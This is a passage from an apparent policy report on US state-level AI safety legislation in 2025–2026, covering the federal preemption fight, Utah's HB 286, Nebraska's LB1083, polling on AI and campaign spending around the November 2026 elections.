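Republicans made up nearly half of the signatories again by June 2026, although the November letter might have suggested that they were starting to follow the president. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) warned of "creeping polarization" and cited Vice President Vance's argument that preemption would stop "progressive" states from controlling AI. Only 51 people signed both the first letter and the last, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*, so the changes in the Republican share may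 depend mostly on whom the organisers reached. The 2026 letter is more relevant to safety bills, because its signatories were defending the states' power to regulate how companies develop models.

On 2 December, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Several Republican governors and members of Congress had joined Democrats in opposing preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted that it was never clear what the text would have been, so legislators had opposed the proposal without being able to read it.

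### The executive order

Trump signed the order on 11 December, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and assigns the work to several parts of the government. The table summarises the order's text in the Federal Register (2025).

| Who | Task | Deadline |
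|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Deny states on that list leftover broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks | 90 days to set the conditions |
| All agencies | Work out whether they can attach similar conditions to other grants | None |
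| Federal Communications Commission | Start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers | 90 days |
| White House advisers | Draft a national AI law for Congress | None |

The order names only one state, Colorado, and claims that Colorado's AI Act could force models to give false answers to avoid discrimination. But the Commerce Department also had to look for laws that might make companies disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which could include transparency laws like SB 53. Two months after the order, the administration also intervened in Utah, a Republican state, by pressing a Republican lawmaker to drop a transparency bill (Axios' *White House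 pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026)).

The exception for child safety applies only to the national law that the advisers draft. Their draft must not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI. The exception doesn't apply to the lawsuits or the funding conditions, so the task force could still challenge a state's child-safety law in court. The order has no exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

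The order has no direct effect on state laws, which stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. The task force can argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations, but a judge has to agree. Agencies can withhold money only where Congress has given them the power to do so, and the order limits the broadband penalty to what federal law allows. Even so, a legislator in a state that depends on federal grants might drop a bill rather than risk losing them.

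Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order. Her year-end deadline may explain the timing, but she and the legislative leaders completed the frontier AI law knowing that the federal government might sue over it.

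## Early 2026: Republican sponsors and the White House

In January 2026, a month after Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws, Republicans in Utah and Nebraska introduced safety bills that borrowed heavily from California's SB 53. Both also included duties to protect children. A Republican had already sponsored a frontier bill in Michigan, HB 4668, but the Utah bill brought the White House into open conflict with a state legislator from its own party.

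### What Utah's HB 286 would have required

Doug Fiefia, the former Google employee who had organised Utah legislators against the federal ban, introduced HB 286 on 20 January. AI experts and child-safety groups helped shape it, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The Secure AI Project and Encode, which had both backed SB 53, endorsed it.

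The version of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) that reached the House floor used California's thresholds for training compute and revenue, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a "public safety plan", Utah's name for a safety framework. Its deadlines for reporting incidents matched California's, and its maximum fines matched New York's.

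Fiefia's bill also required a child protection plan from any large frontier developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. The developer had to explain how it would prevent the chatbot from behaving in ways that, in a person, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a child injury or severe emotional distress. A smaller company that built a companion chatbot on someone else's model would not have needed a plan, even if many children used it.

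Utah's HB 286 had stricter incident-reporting rules than California's SB 53. SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone is hurt. HB 286 would have required a report of any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and of any loss of control that materially raised catastrophic risk.

### A unanimous committee and no final vote

Fiefia presented the bill to a House committee on 27 January with Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Six people from groups and businesses concerned with children's use of technology spoke in favour, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026). TechNet and the Abundance Institute, which generally oppose heavy regulation of technology, spoke against. The committee approved the bill 8 to 0, with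 two members absent. Fiefia, who sits on the committee, was one of the eight.

Fiefia told members about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*). Raine's family is suing OpenAI. On the House floor, Fiefia said the company had rushed out its model to beat a competitor and ignored its own safety protocols (Utah Public Radio, *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*). If he was right, the case was a good argument for making companies follow their own safety plans, but much weaker support for the bill's provisions on weapons and cyberattacks.

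Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, then moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means setting it aside without killing it. The House never took a final vote.

The White House memo is dated 12 February, a week after Snider's motion, which FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates to 5 February. Utah Public Radio instead places the memo a few days before the motion. The memo therefore came too late to be the reason House leaders set the bill aside, though private pressure might have been. Deseret News (2026) reported that they had put off the vote because of unresolved questions about the bill. When Axios revealed the memo in mid-February, White House officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, so the first conversations may have come before the motion. The memo better explains why the leaders never brought the bill back.

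The White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader of the state Senate. In it, the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo offered no legal argument and no suggested amendments. A source told Axios that a White House official had made clear that Fiefia could do nothing to satisfy the official.

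According to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker, the bill went back to the House Rules Committee on 3 March, with the session nearly over. It did not pass. Melissa McKay, who had testified for the bill, said the memo had caused "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)).

Some Utah Republicans welcomed the bill's failure. State senator Dan McCay objected that it went beyond child safety by protecting whistleblowers and making companies disclose risks. "It would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business," he told the Associated Press (Riccardi (2026), in *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*). Fiefia was already running for McCay's Senate seat and beat him in the Republican primary that June. His win shows that a Utah Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win a primary,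 but it doesn't show that he won because of HB 286. The president of the state Senate lost the same night, and KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) suggests that voters were also angry about data centers.

### The administration's reasons

Michael McKell, the Republican who was to carry HB 286 in the Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns but didn't explain them (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz sympathised with those concerns and objected to state law "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, 2026).

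The bill's text gave little support to Schultz's objection. It put no duties on the federal government, excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and let companies redact anything that might harm national security. A stronger objection would have been that a small state office would receive regular summaries of the dangers of unreleased models and might not keep them secure. Trade groups had raised much the same concern about SB 53.

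David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had long complained about a patchwork of state laws. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* points out that he had praised Governor Hochul for bringing New York's RAISE Act closer to SB 53, which Fiefia's Utah bill also followed. The patchwork complaint therefore seems a poor reason to call the bill unfixable, although its broader incident reports and second safety plan would have given companies some extra work.

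The White House published a fuller position on 20 March in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States also couldn't penalise a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model. They could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and would keep control of zoning and their own use of AI.

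If the administration already held this view in February, the word "unfixable" makes more sense. An amendment could have made HB 286 cheaper to comply with, but Utah would still have been regulating frontier developers. Fiefia was right that the bill set no technical standards, but it did affect development, which he denied. A developer's plan had to cover how it secured unreleased weights and used its models internally, and the developer had to follow the plan.

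The recommendations would do much less about catastrophic risk than the state laws they would displace. They ask Congress to make sure national security agencies have the expertise to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers. They don't ask it to make developers publish safety frameworks or report incidents, and they recommend against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. They go further on children, calling for features that reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation in chatbots that minors are likely to use.

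In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), a White House official said the administration had never told a state it couldn't protect children, but did not specifically address the Utah memo. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said companies needed the certainty that only Congress could provide. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable, but wanted states to keep their powers until a strong federal law existed. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing, because it took too long.

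Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, also defended the states, but he promised to intervene only against "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", which he distinguished from developing a model to compete with China. His argument supported the child-safety part of Fiefia's bill but not the rest.

### The Republican letter of 3 March

On the day HB 286 went back to the Rules Committee, 51 Republican state legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump. They praised his AI policy but said they were "deeply concerned" that officials were pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon their bills. They asked the White House to stop trying to block state AI laws, "including those advanced by Republican legislatures".

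The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), argued that state regulation was a conservative cause and called the states "laboratories of democracy". Its examples were deepfakes, manipulative design, chatbots that pass for people, and data centres on local land. It mentioned "risks at leading AI labs" without specifying them. As in the campaign against the federal ban the year before, Republicans based their case on federalism and protecting children, and said little about catastrophic risks.

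The signatories made up a little over 1% of the country's Republican state legislators. Thirteen came from Ohio, including Thad Claggett, who was revising his own bill to deny AI any form of legal personhood. Only two came from Utah, Senator Heidi Balderree and Representative Paul Cutler, who had voted for HB 286 in committee, although more than half of Utah's legislators had signed Fiefia's letter against the federal ban the year before. Different people organised the two letters, and they may not have asked the same legislators to sign. The earlier letter also let Utah Republicans oppose the ban by writing to their own senators about a provision in a huge budget bill, whereas the 2026 letter told Trump directly that his staff were wrong.

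### Nebraska's LB1083

Tanya Storer, a Republican in Nebraska's officially nonpartisan legislature, introduced LB1083 on 15 January. The bill put duties on large frontier developers and, separately, on large chatbot providers, so unlike Utah's bill, it could cover a company that offered a popular chatbot but trained no frontier models. It set fines of up to $1 million per violation for developers and up to $50,000 for chatbot providers. It also allowed the attorney general to update its definitions each year, a power that California's legislators had removed from SB 53.

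At the hearing on 9 February, Storer called the bill a "light approach" and talked mainly about children. She described teenagers who had killed themselves after chatbots encouraged them to, and said families needed to know that companies were being honest about the risks (Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*). She also mentioned reports of AI systems producing instructions for dangerous weapons and cyberattacks. Storer thought the bill complied with Trump's executive order because the order let states regulate AI for minors, but the order's child-safety exception applied only to the federal bill that Trump's advisers were drafting.

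Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, who had testified for Michigan's bill, said most legislators lacked the expertise to write technical rules for AI. He recommended the approach transparency bills take, letting developers write their own standards and making them publish the results, "so we can hold them to their own promises".

Bebe Strnad, from the attorney general's office, agreed that the bill left technical decisions to developers and gave the state a way to hold them to their own standards. Her support mattered because her office would have had to enforce the law. But the danger she described was chatbots encouraging "alarming conduct", and she said the state couldn't ignore such stories.

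The committee heard from seven supporters of LB1083 besides Storer, including the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the Nebraska Family Alliance, and from one neutral witness. Nobody testified against the bill, but Tech Nebraska, part of the state's chamber of commerce, opposed it in a written comment. It called the rules "overly broad", warned that they might conflict with federal efforts, and questioned whether an attorney general could constitutionally rewrite a law's definitions (Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots* (2026)). At the same hearing, Tech Nebraska and Google testified for LB1185, a narrower bill on chatbots and minors.

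Storer made LB1083 her priority bill for the session, which improved its chances of reaching the floor. The committee then advanced it 7 to 0, with one member absent, but recommended an amendment that replaced its entire text with a different bill, LB939, by Senator Dave Murman. The vote is therefore not evidence of support for a safety bill. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) describes the substitute as a law on chatbots with human-like features. It would have kept minors off them, required companies to put users' wellbeing ahead of profit, and let parents sue. The substitute was harsher on chatbot companies than Storer's proposal, but it contained nothing about catastrophic risk.

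The amended bill reached the floor calendar on 24 March, four days after the White House published its recommendations. In its statement, the committee doesn't mention the recommendations or explain the swap. The legislature indefinitely postponed LB1083 on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). By then the narrower LB1185 had become law as part of a bill on agricultural data, LB525, which passed 49 to 0 (LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026)).

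### Florida's chatbot bill

The White House also contacted Florida legislators about SB 482, a bill that didn't specifically regulate frontier developers. Tom Leek, a Republican, sponsored it, and Governor Ron DeSantis campaigned for it as an "AI Bill of Rights". It would have barred companion chatbots from talking to minors without a parent's consent, made them remind users that they weren't talking to a human, and let parents opt their children out of AI tools at school. Companies would have faced fines of up to $50,000.

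The Florida Senate passed the bill on 4 March with two votes against, both from Republicans. Daniel Perez, the Republican Speaker of the House, refused to bring it up. He said the House and the White House were "on the same page" and that AI was a matter for the federal government (Caputo (2026), in *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*).

Perez may have meant what he said, but he had another reason to let the bill die. The two chambers were feuding so badly that they had made little progress on the budget, and several other Senate bills were stuck in the House. DeSantis later added AI to the agenda of a special session in April. The Associated Press also reported that AI bills had stalled in Republican-controlled Louisiana and Missouri because of resistance from the Trump administration.

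### Child safety and catastrophic risk in one bill

Fiefia and Storer each added child protection to a California-style transparency bill. The child protection provisions brought in witnesses who had seldom testified for frontier bills, such as parents' groups in Utah and religious organisations in Nebraska. The sponsors could also name someone who had died, which Yoshua Bengio and Kevin Esvelt could not do when they testified in California. Republicans who distrust business regulation in general may still want to regulate what a company says to children.

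Jacobson and colleagues, who studied how state AI bills become partisan, would probably call this subsystem shopping, because it moves frontier AI into the more familiar politics of protecting families. It seems to have worked in Utah's committee, but afterwards legislators and officials could support the part about children and drop the rest.

| Bill | Covers catastrophic risk? | Covers children? | What happened |
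|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Yes | Yes | Passed committee 8–0; no final House vote |
| Utah HB 438 | No | Yes | Passed the House; failed in the Senate 12–15 |
| Nebraska LB1083, as introduced | Yes | Yes | Committee voted to replace the whole text; died on the floor calendar |
| Nebraska LB1185 | No | Yes | Became law within LB525 |
| Florida SB 482 | No | Yes | Passed the Senate; no House vote |

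Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, covered companion chatbots and users' data. Speaker Schultz called it the one the House would move forward with "for sure", and Cullimore expected the Senate to like it because it was about consumer protection, Deseret News reported. Leaving out catastrophic risk helped Fiefia get the bill through the House. The Senate rejected it on 5 March, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026).

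Nebraska's witness lists show that the two groups of supporters were only loosely allied. The Catholic Conference and the Family Alliance testified for Storer's bill and also for LB939, the chatbot bill that replaced it. LB939 would still have given them much of what they wanted, while the Secure AI Project would have lost the duties on frontier developers. Storer also lost a possible ally by combining those duties with chatbot rules, since Tech Nebraska accepted a bill on chatbots and minors but opposed hers.

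The Utah committee did not vote on the two plans separately, so its vote doesn't show which of the two subjects persuaded members.

### A poll of Ohio legislators

On 2 March, the day before the Republican letter, an anonymous survey asked members of Ohio's General Assembly who should regulate AI, and forty answered. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* gives the results as percentages of each party's respondents. The percentages exactly match a split of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so they can be converted to numbers of people.

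| AI should be regulated | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| At the federal level | 73% (11) | 28% (7) |
| At the state level | 7% (1) | 40% (10) |
| Undecided | 20% (3) | 24% (6) |
| Not at all | none reported | 8% (2) |

If one person changed their answer, the Democratic figures would move by about 7 points and the Republican ones by 4. For a random sample of 25, the margin of error on the 40% is about plus or minus 19 points, so we can't tell from the poll whether Ohio's Republicans prefer state regulation to federal. The evidence for a gap between the parties is stronger. If party made no difference, a gap as large as the one on federal regulation would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, and a gap as large as the one on state regulation about 3% of the time.

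These calculations assume that the 40 respondents were a random sample, but they chose to answer and made up less than a third of the legislature's 132 members. Ohio's Republicans may also be keener on state AI laws than Republicans elsewhere, since the state supplied a quarter of the signatures on the next day's letter.

The question also combined whether to regulate AI with who should do it. A Democrat who chose federal regulation might still vote for a state bill while Congress did nothing, as many Democrats had in California and New York. Republicans controlled both chambers in Ohio, so a Democrat there might have expected little from state regulation. The survey asked about AI in general, so a Republican who wanted the state to regulate it could have been thinking of chatbots, deepfakes or schools.

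## 2025 to November 2026: voters' views, lobbying and campaign money

In 2026 polls, most Americans in both parties said AI was developing too fast, and large majorities wanted rules for it. But very few ranked AI among their top issues, so a state legislator who voted against a safety bill had little to fear from voters. Technology investors and supporters of AI safety both put money into that year's elections. Scott Wiener, who had sponsored California's frontier AI law, and Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's, ran for Congress.

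### What neutral pollsters found

In late September, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 people. About eight in ten, with similar shares in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the federal government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Opponents of state bills rely heavily on the argument about competition with China, but most voters don't seem to share those opponents' priorities.

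*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five national surveys that chose people at random, leaving out panels that anyone can join. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the answers offered. When the Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a March telephone survey reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the reverse.

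Pollsters also asked about human extinction, and the results varied widely. In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat. Roser takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but that reads a lot into "somewhat concerned", which is an easy answer when a caller has just raised human extinction. In a Politico poll the same month, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, in the newsletter Transformer). In an early June poll that asked whether extinction was likely, only 27% said it was.

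The gap between the parties may have grown during the year. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found a small gap in late winter, and so did YouGov (2026) around the start of June. By late September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and AP-NORC both found gaps of more than 20 points.

| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
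|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Negative about AI | 45% | 38% |
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Pew, June (from Roser) | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |
| YouGov, September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

Both September polls came within two weeks of President Trump's complaint about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, so some Republicans may have followed his lead. But only two of the five questions are nearly the same, and different pollsters asked them. YouGov draws on a panel of volunteers, while AP-NORC recruits at random. More than half of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

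### How the alternative changes the answer

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for advanced AI. One policy it tested was a ban on AI more powerful than today's that would last until research proves such systems safe. The ban was chosen by 63% of voters when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

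A campaigner could quote either number. The institute interprets the 63% mostly as a rejection of having no rules. Its headline result, that voters prefer mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, has much the same weakness, because the description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. State legislators have rarely had to choose between those two options. In California, they had to decide whether to make companies liable for a catastrophe or only require them to publish their safety plans, which the survey didn't ask about.

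When asked who should lead on safety standards, an issue closer to what divides legislators, 67% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters chose government over companies. In the 2021 survey of state legislators, only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation. Republican voters may favour regulation more than their legislators do, but the legislators could also choose soft governance, a middle option that wasn't available to voters. 70% of Republican voters and 68% of Democratic voters supported whistleblower protections, which fits the California Senate's 37–0 vote for the early version of SB 53.

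The institute recruited its respondents from online panels that anyone can join, the kind Roser excluded because they can give badly biased results. Weighting the answers by age, education and past vote corrects only part of that bias.

### Polls by other groups with a position

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, opposes preemption. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the institute's survey of almost 6,200 people nationally and in six states, five of them Republican. Nationally, 62% thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. When the AI Policy Institute offered people three options, 50% wanted states to regulate until Congress passes a law, 20% wanted states to set their own rules regardless, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating. Even among Republicans, only 20% wanted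 to bar them. The most popular answer is close to what many state legislators said when they opposed the federal ban in 2025.

Toscano and Stone also described five harms and asked whether the AI company should face major fines. About 70% said yes for a chatbot that persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, the same share for one that gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% for an AI that went rogue and shut down a power plant. Sponsors in Utah and Nebraska had talked mostly about children when presenting their bills, and this result suggests they could have said more about catastrophes without losing voters. However, the question didn't mention costs, and it asked about punishment after a disaster, which is easier to support than paperwork beforehand.

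In an experiment, the researchers told each respondent about one candidate, whose party and position on AI were varied at random, and asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Voters in both parties favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. In the most Republican states, Republican candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws lost support, even among Republican voters. In Democratic states, Republican voters slightly preferred such candidates, which contradicts the report's claim that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners". People are poor judges of what would change their vote, so the experiment is better evidence of which positions they like than of how many votes a position would change.

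The US Chamber of Commerce, which wants federal law to override comprehensive state AI laws, surveyed small businesses in 2025. CIO Dive (2025) reported that 65% of them worried about the compliance and litigation costs of differing state laws, up 14 points from 2024. The question covered privacy and technology laws as well as AI, and few if any of these businesses would be subject to a frontier AI law.

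When Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286 in Utah in January 2026, the announcement published by Utah Policy said that a "staggering 90% of Utah voters support the bill". But in the survey result it describes, 90% supported making AI developers adopt safety protocols to "manage critical risks and protect children", 76% strongly. The announcement refers to attached findings but doesn't itself name the pollster, the sponsor, the sample size or the dates. It quotes two groups that were campaigning for the bill, the Secure AI Project and Encode.

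As described, the question combined catastrophic risk with child protection, as the bill did, and included no argument against either. A voter who cared only about children would have said yes. The survey also came before the announcement, so most respondents had probably never heard of HB 286. Utah voters do seem to want AI regulation, since Toscano and Stone's Utah sample was at least about as favourable to it as the country as a whole. But the 90% measures support for a goal, and legislators can learn little from it about what voters would think of this bill after hearing both sides.

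### Why broad support moves few votes

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the early June poll of 3,008 registered voters on extinction. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues.

25% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two issues, and about 2% expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. That 2% is roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The percentages are rounded, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to make people barely more likely to treat it as a political priority. With only two choices, someone can worry about AI and still put prices and health care first, so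 the result doesn't show that these voters don't care.

Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger from AI will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compared it to abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

Polls just before the November elections found that AI was even less of a priority for voters. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters answer freely, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. According to the article, AI outranked crime and gun policy in a separate Times/Siena poll of battleground states, but it got less than 1% of responses, so a few respondents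 could change the order.

Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety network Public First, says politics is about bringing together voters with intense views, even if there are few of them. Hashim and colleagues note that people who vote only on guns or abortion can swing elections. AI voters could do the same, but the gun and abortion movements spent decades organising theirs. Until a similar movement exists for AI, legislators will hear mostly from companies, advocacy groups and party leaders. Fiefia could cite 90% support, but HB 286 did not get a final vote after the White House opposed it.

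### Lobbying and campaign groups

Companies pay lobbyists to work on state bills, but it is hard to find out how much they spend on a particular bill. Disclosure rules vary by state. In California, employers of lobbyists report their total spending and list the bills they worked on, but not how much they spent on each, so their reports don't show the total spent on the campaigns against SB 1047 or SB 53. The amendments to SB 53 are better evidence of what lobbying achieved.

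Money in federal elections is easier to follow. Much of it goes through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The best-known one on AI is Leading the Future, which wants less regulation and has supported overriding state AI laws without replacing them with an equivalent federal standard. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The sums below come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), which draws on federal filings and the groups' announcements up to mid-October.

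| Group | Position on AI regulation | Reported money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Against most of it | $28.4 million spent, including $8.2 million against Bores; over $20 million left |
| Public First, backed by Anthropic | For | Another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener |
| Tomorrow Together | For | $4 million in spending announced |
| Guardrails Alliance | For | $1.65 million in new donations; $1.2 million spent against candidates backed by Leading the Future |

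Leading the Future's spending and remaining cash add up to about half of the original $100 million. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Some of the remaining gap may be pledges that donors never paid or overheads not included in the spending total. The group received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

Hashim and Irwin describe a safety coalition willing to outspend Leading the Future. The pro-safety spending they list comes to about $8 million, roughly what Leading the Future spent against Bores alone. The true total is higher because the list omits Public First's earlier spending, but these figures don't show that the safety groups had matched Leading the Future's spending. Transformer's writers also openly favour regulation and call Trump's position on AI "terrible policy".

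According to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), the directors of another campaign group, Innovation Council Action, include executives at the venture capital firm of David Sacks, who had pressed for preemption of state AI laws as the White House's AI adviser.

### Bores loses and Wiener wins

Bores ran for a House seat in New York City and lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had spent 29% of its total on defeating him. Hashim and Irwin call the result "hardly a win" for the group, because Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. They are right if the group's aim was to keep supporters of regulation out of Congress. But the spending could also deter state legislators from sponsoring frontier bills, since they now know that doing so could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising in a later campaign,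 whoever wins the seat.

The result does not show whether the advertising caused Bores to lose. He might have lost without it, and attacks from technology billionaires may even have helped him with some Democrats.

Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat, beating Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, but AI may not have been her reason for backing Chan. Campaign filings show at least $18 million in spending to support Wiener and $5 million to support Chan, according to Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*. Public First's $3 million in October would be about a sixth of Wiener's total. Zhou and Gilman also credit his experience and early start. Waldron (2026),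 in *Maps*, found that he won by large margins in parts of the city with many voters.

Sponsoring two fiercely contested AI bills didn't stop Wiener from winning in the city where many AI companies are based. He and Bores both ran in heavily Democratic districts, so neither race shows how sponsoring a safety bill would affect a Republican or anyone in a closely divided seat. Fiefia's primary win in Utah is the closest Republican example, but AI was only one of the issues in that race.

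### What the November elections showed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists 256 House seats for Democrats to 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. Democrats also won most governor's races. WilmerHale calls AI a "newly prominent issue" and says candidates in both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

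Some candidates also raised catastrophic risk, which isn't among those three subjects. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. In their official guidance to outside groups, Democrats concentrated on data centres and attacked Republicans for supporting tax breaks for the companies that build them. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, so campaigns evidently thought the issue could influence some voters.

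Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the election results. According to The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, Democrats won at least partly because voters were anxious about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The polls on which issues mattered most to voters support Hashim's view, but they would miss AI's influence on a voter who blamed it for a high electricity bill and named the cost of living as the main issue.

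Voters approved more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These measures are the clearest evidence of voters' views because people voted on them directly. But someone can oppose a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity prices without having an opinion on whether a frontier developer should publish a safety framework.

Hashim also reports that pro-safety groups "won big", while Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, its only competitive race. A landslide makes almost any group that backed Democrats look effective, so the win rates are weak evidence of the groups' influence. The results may still change how politicians behave, because a legislator who had feared Leading the Future's money might fear it less after November.

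WilmerHale expects a "dramatic uptick" in AI legislation in both the states and Congress. Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a strong frontier law early in 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption than earlier proposals. Senate Democrats would probably need four or five Republican votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump would have to sign the bill. The wording on preemption would determine how much of the California and New York laws survived.

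## April to December 2026: Illinois, Connecticut and bills to limit AI development

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law. Its SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but also requires yearly independent audits, a requirement California's legislators had dropped from SB 53 ten months earlier. By September, the legislators who had led each of the three laws were asking AI companies to slow down together. In December, California Democrats introduced bills that would let the state limit how fast companies develop AI.

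### Competing bills in Illinois

An Illinois Senate subcommittee heard several AI bills on 9 April. Its chair, the Democrat Bill Cunningham, who sponsored one of the bills, said he wanted to find the best way forward, as Cutinello (2026) reported in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*.

| Bill | Sponsor | What it would have done |
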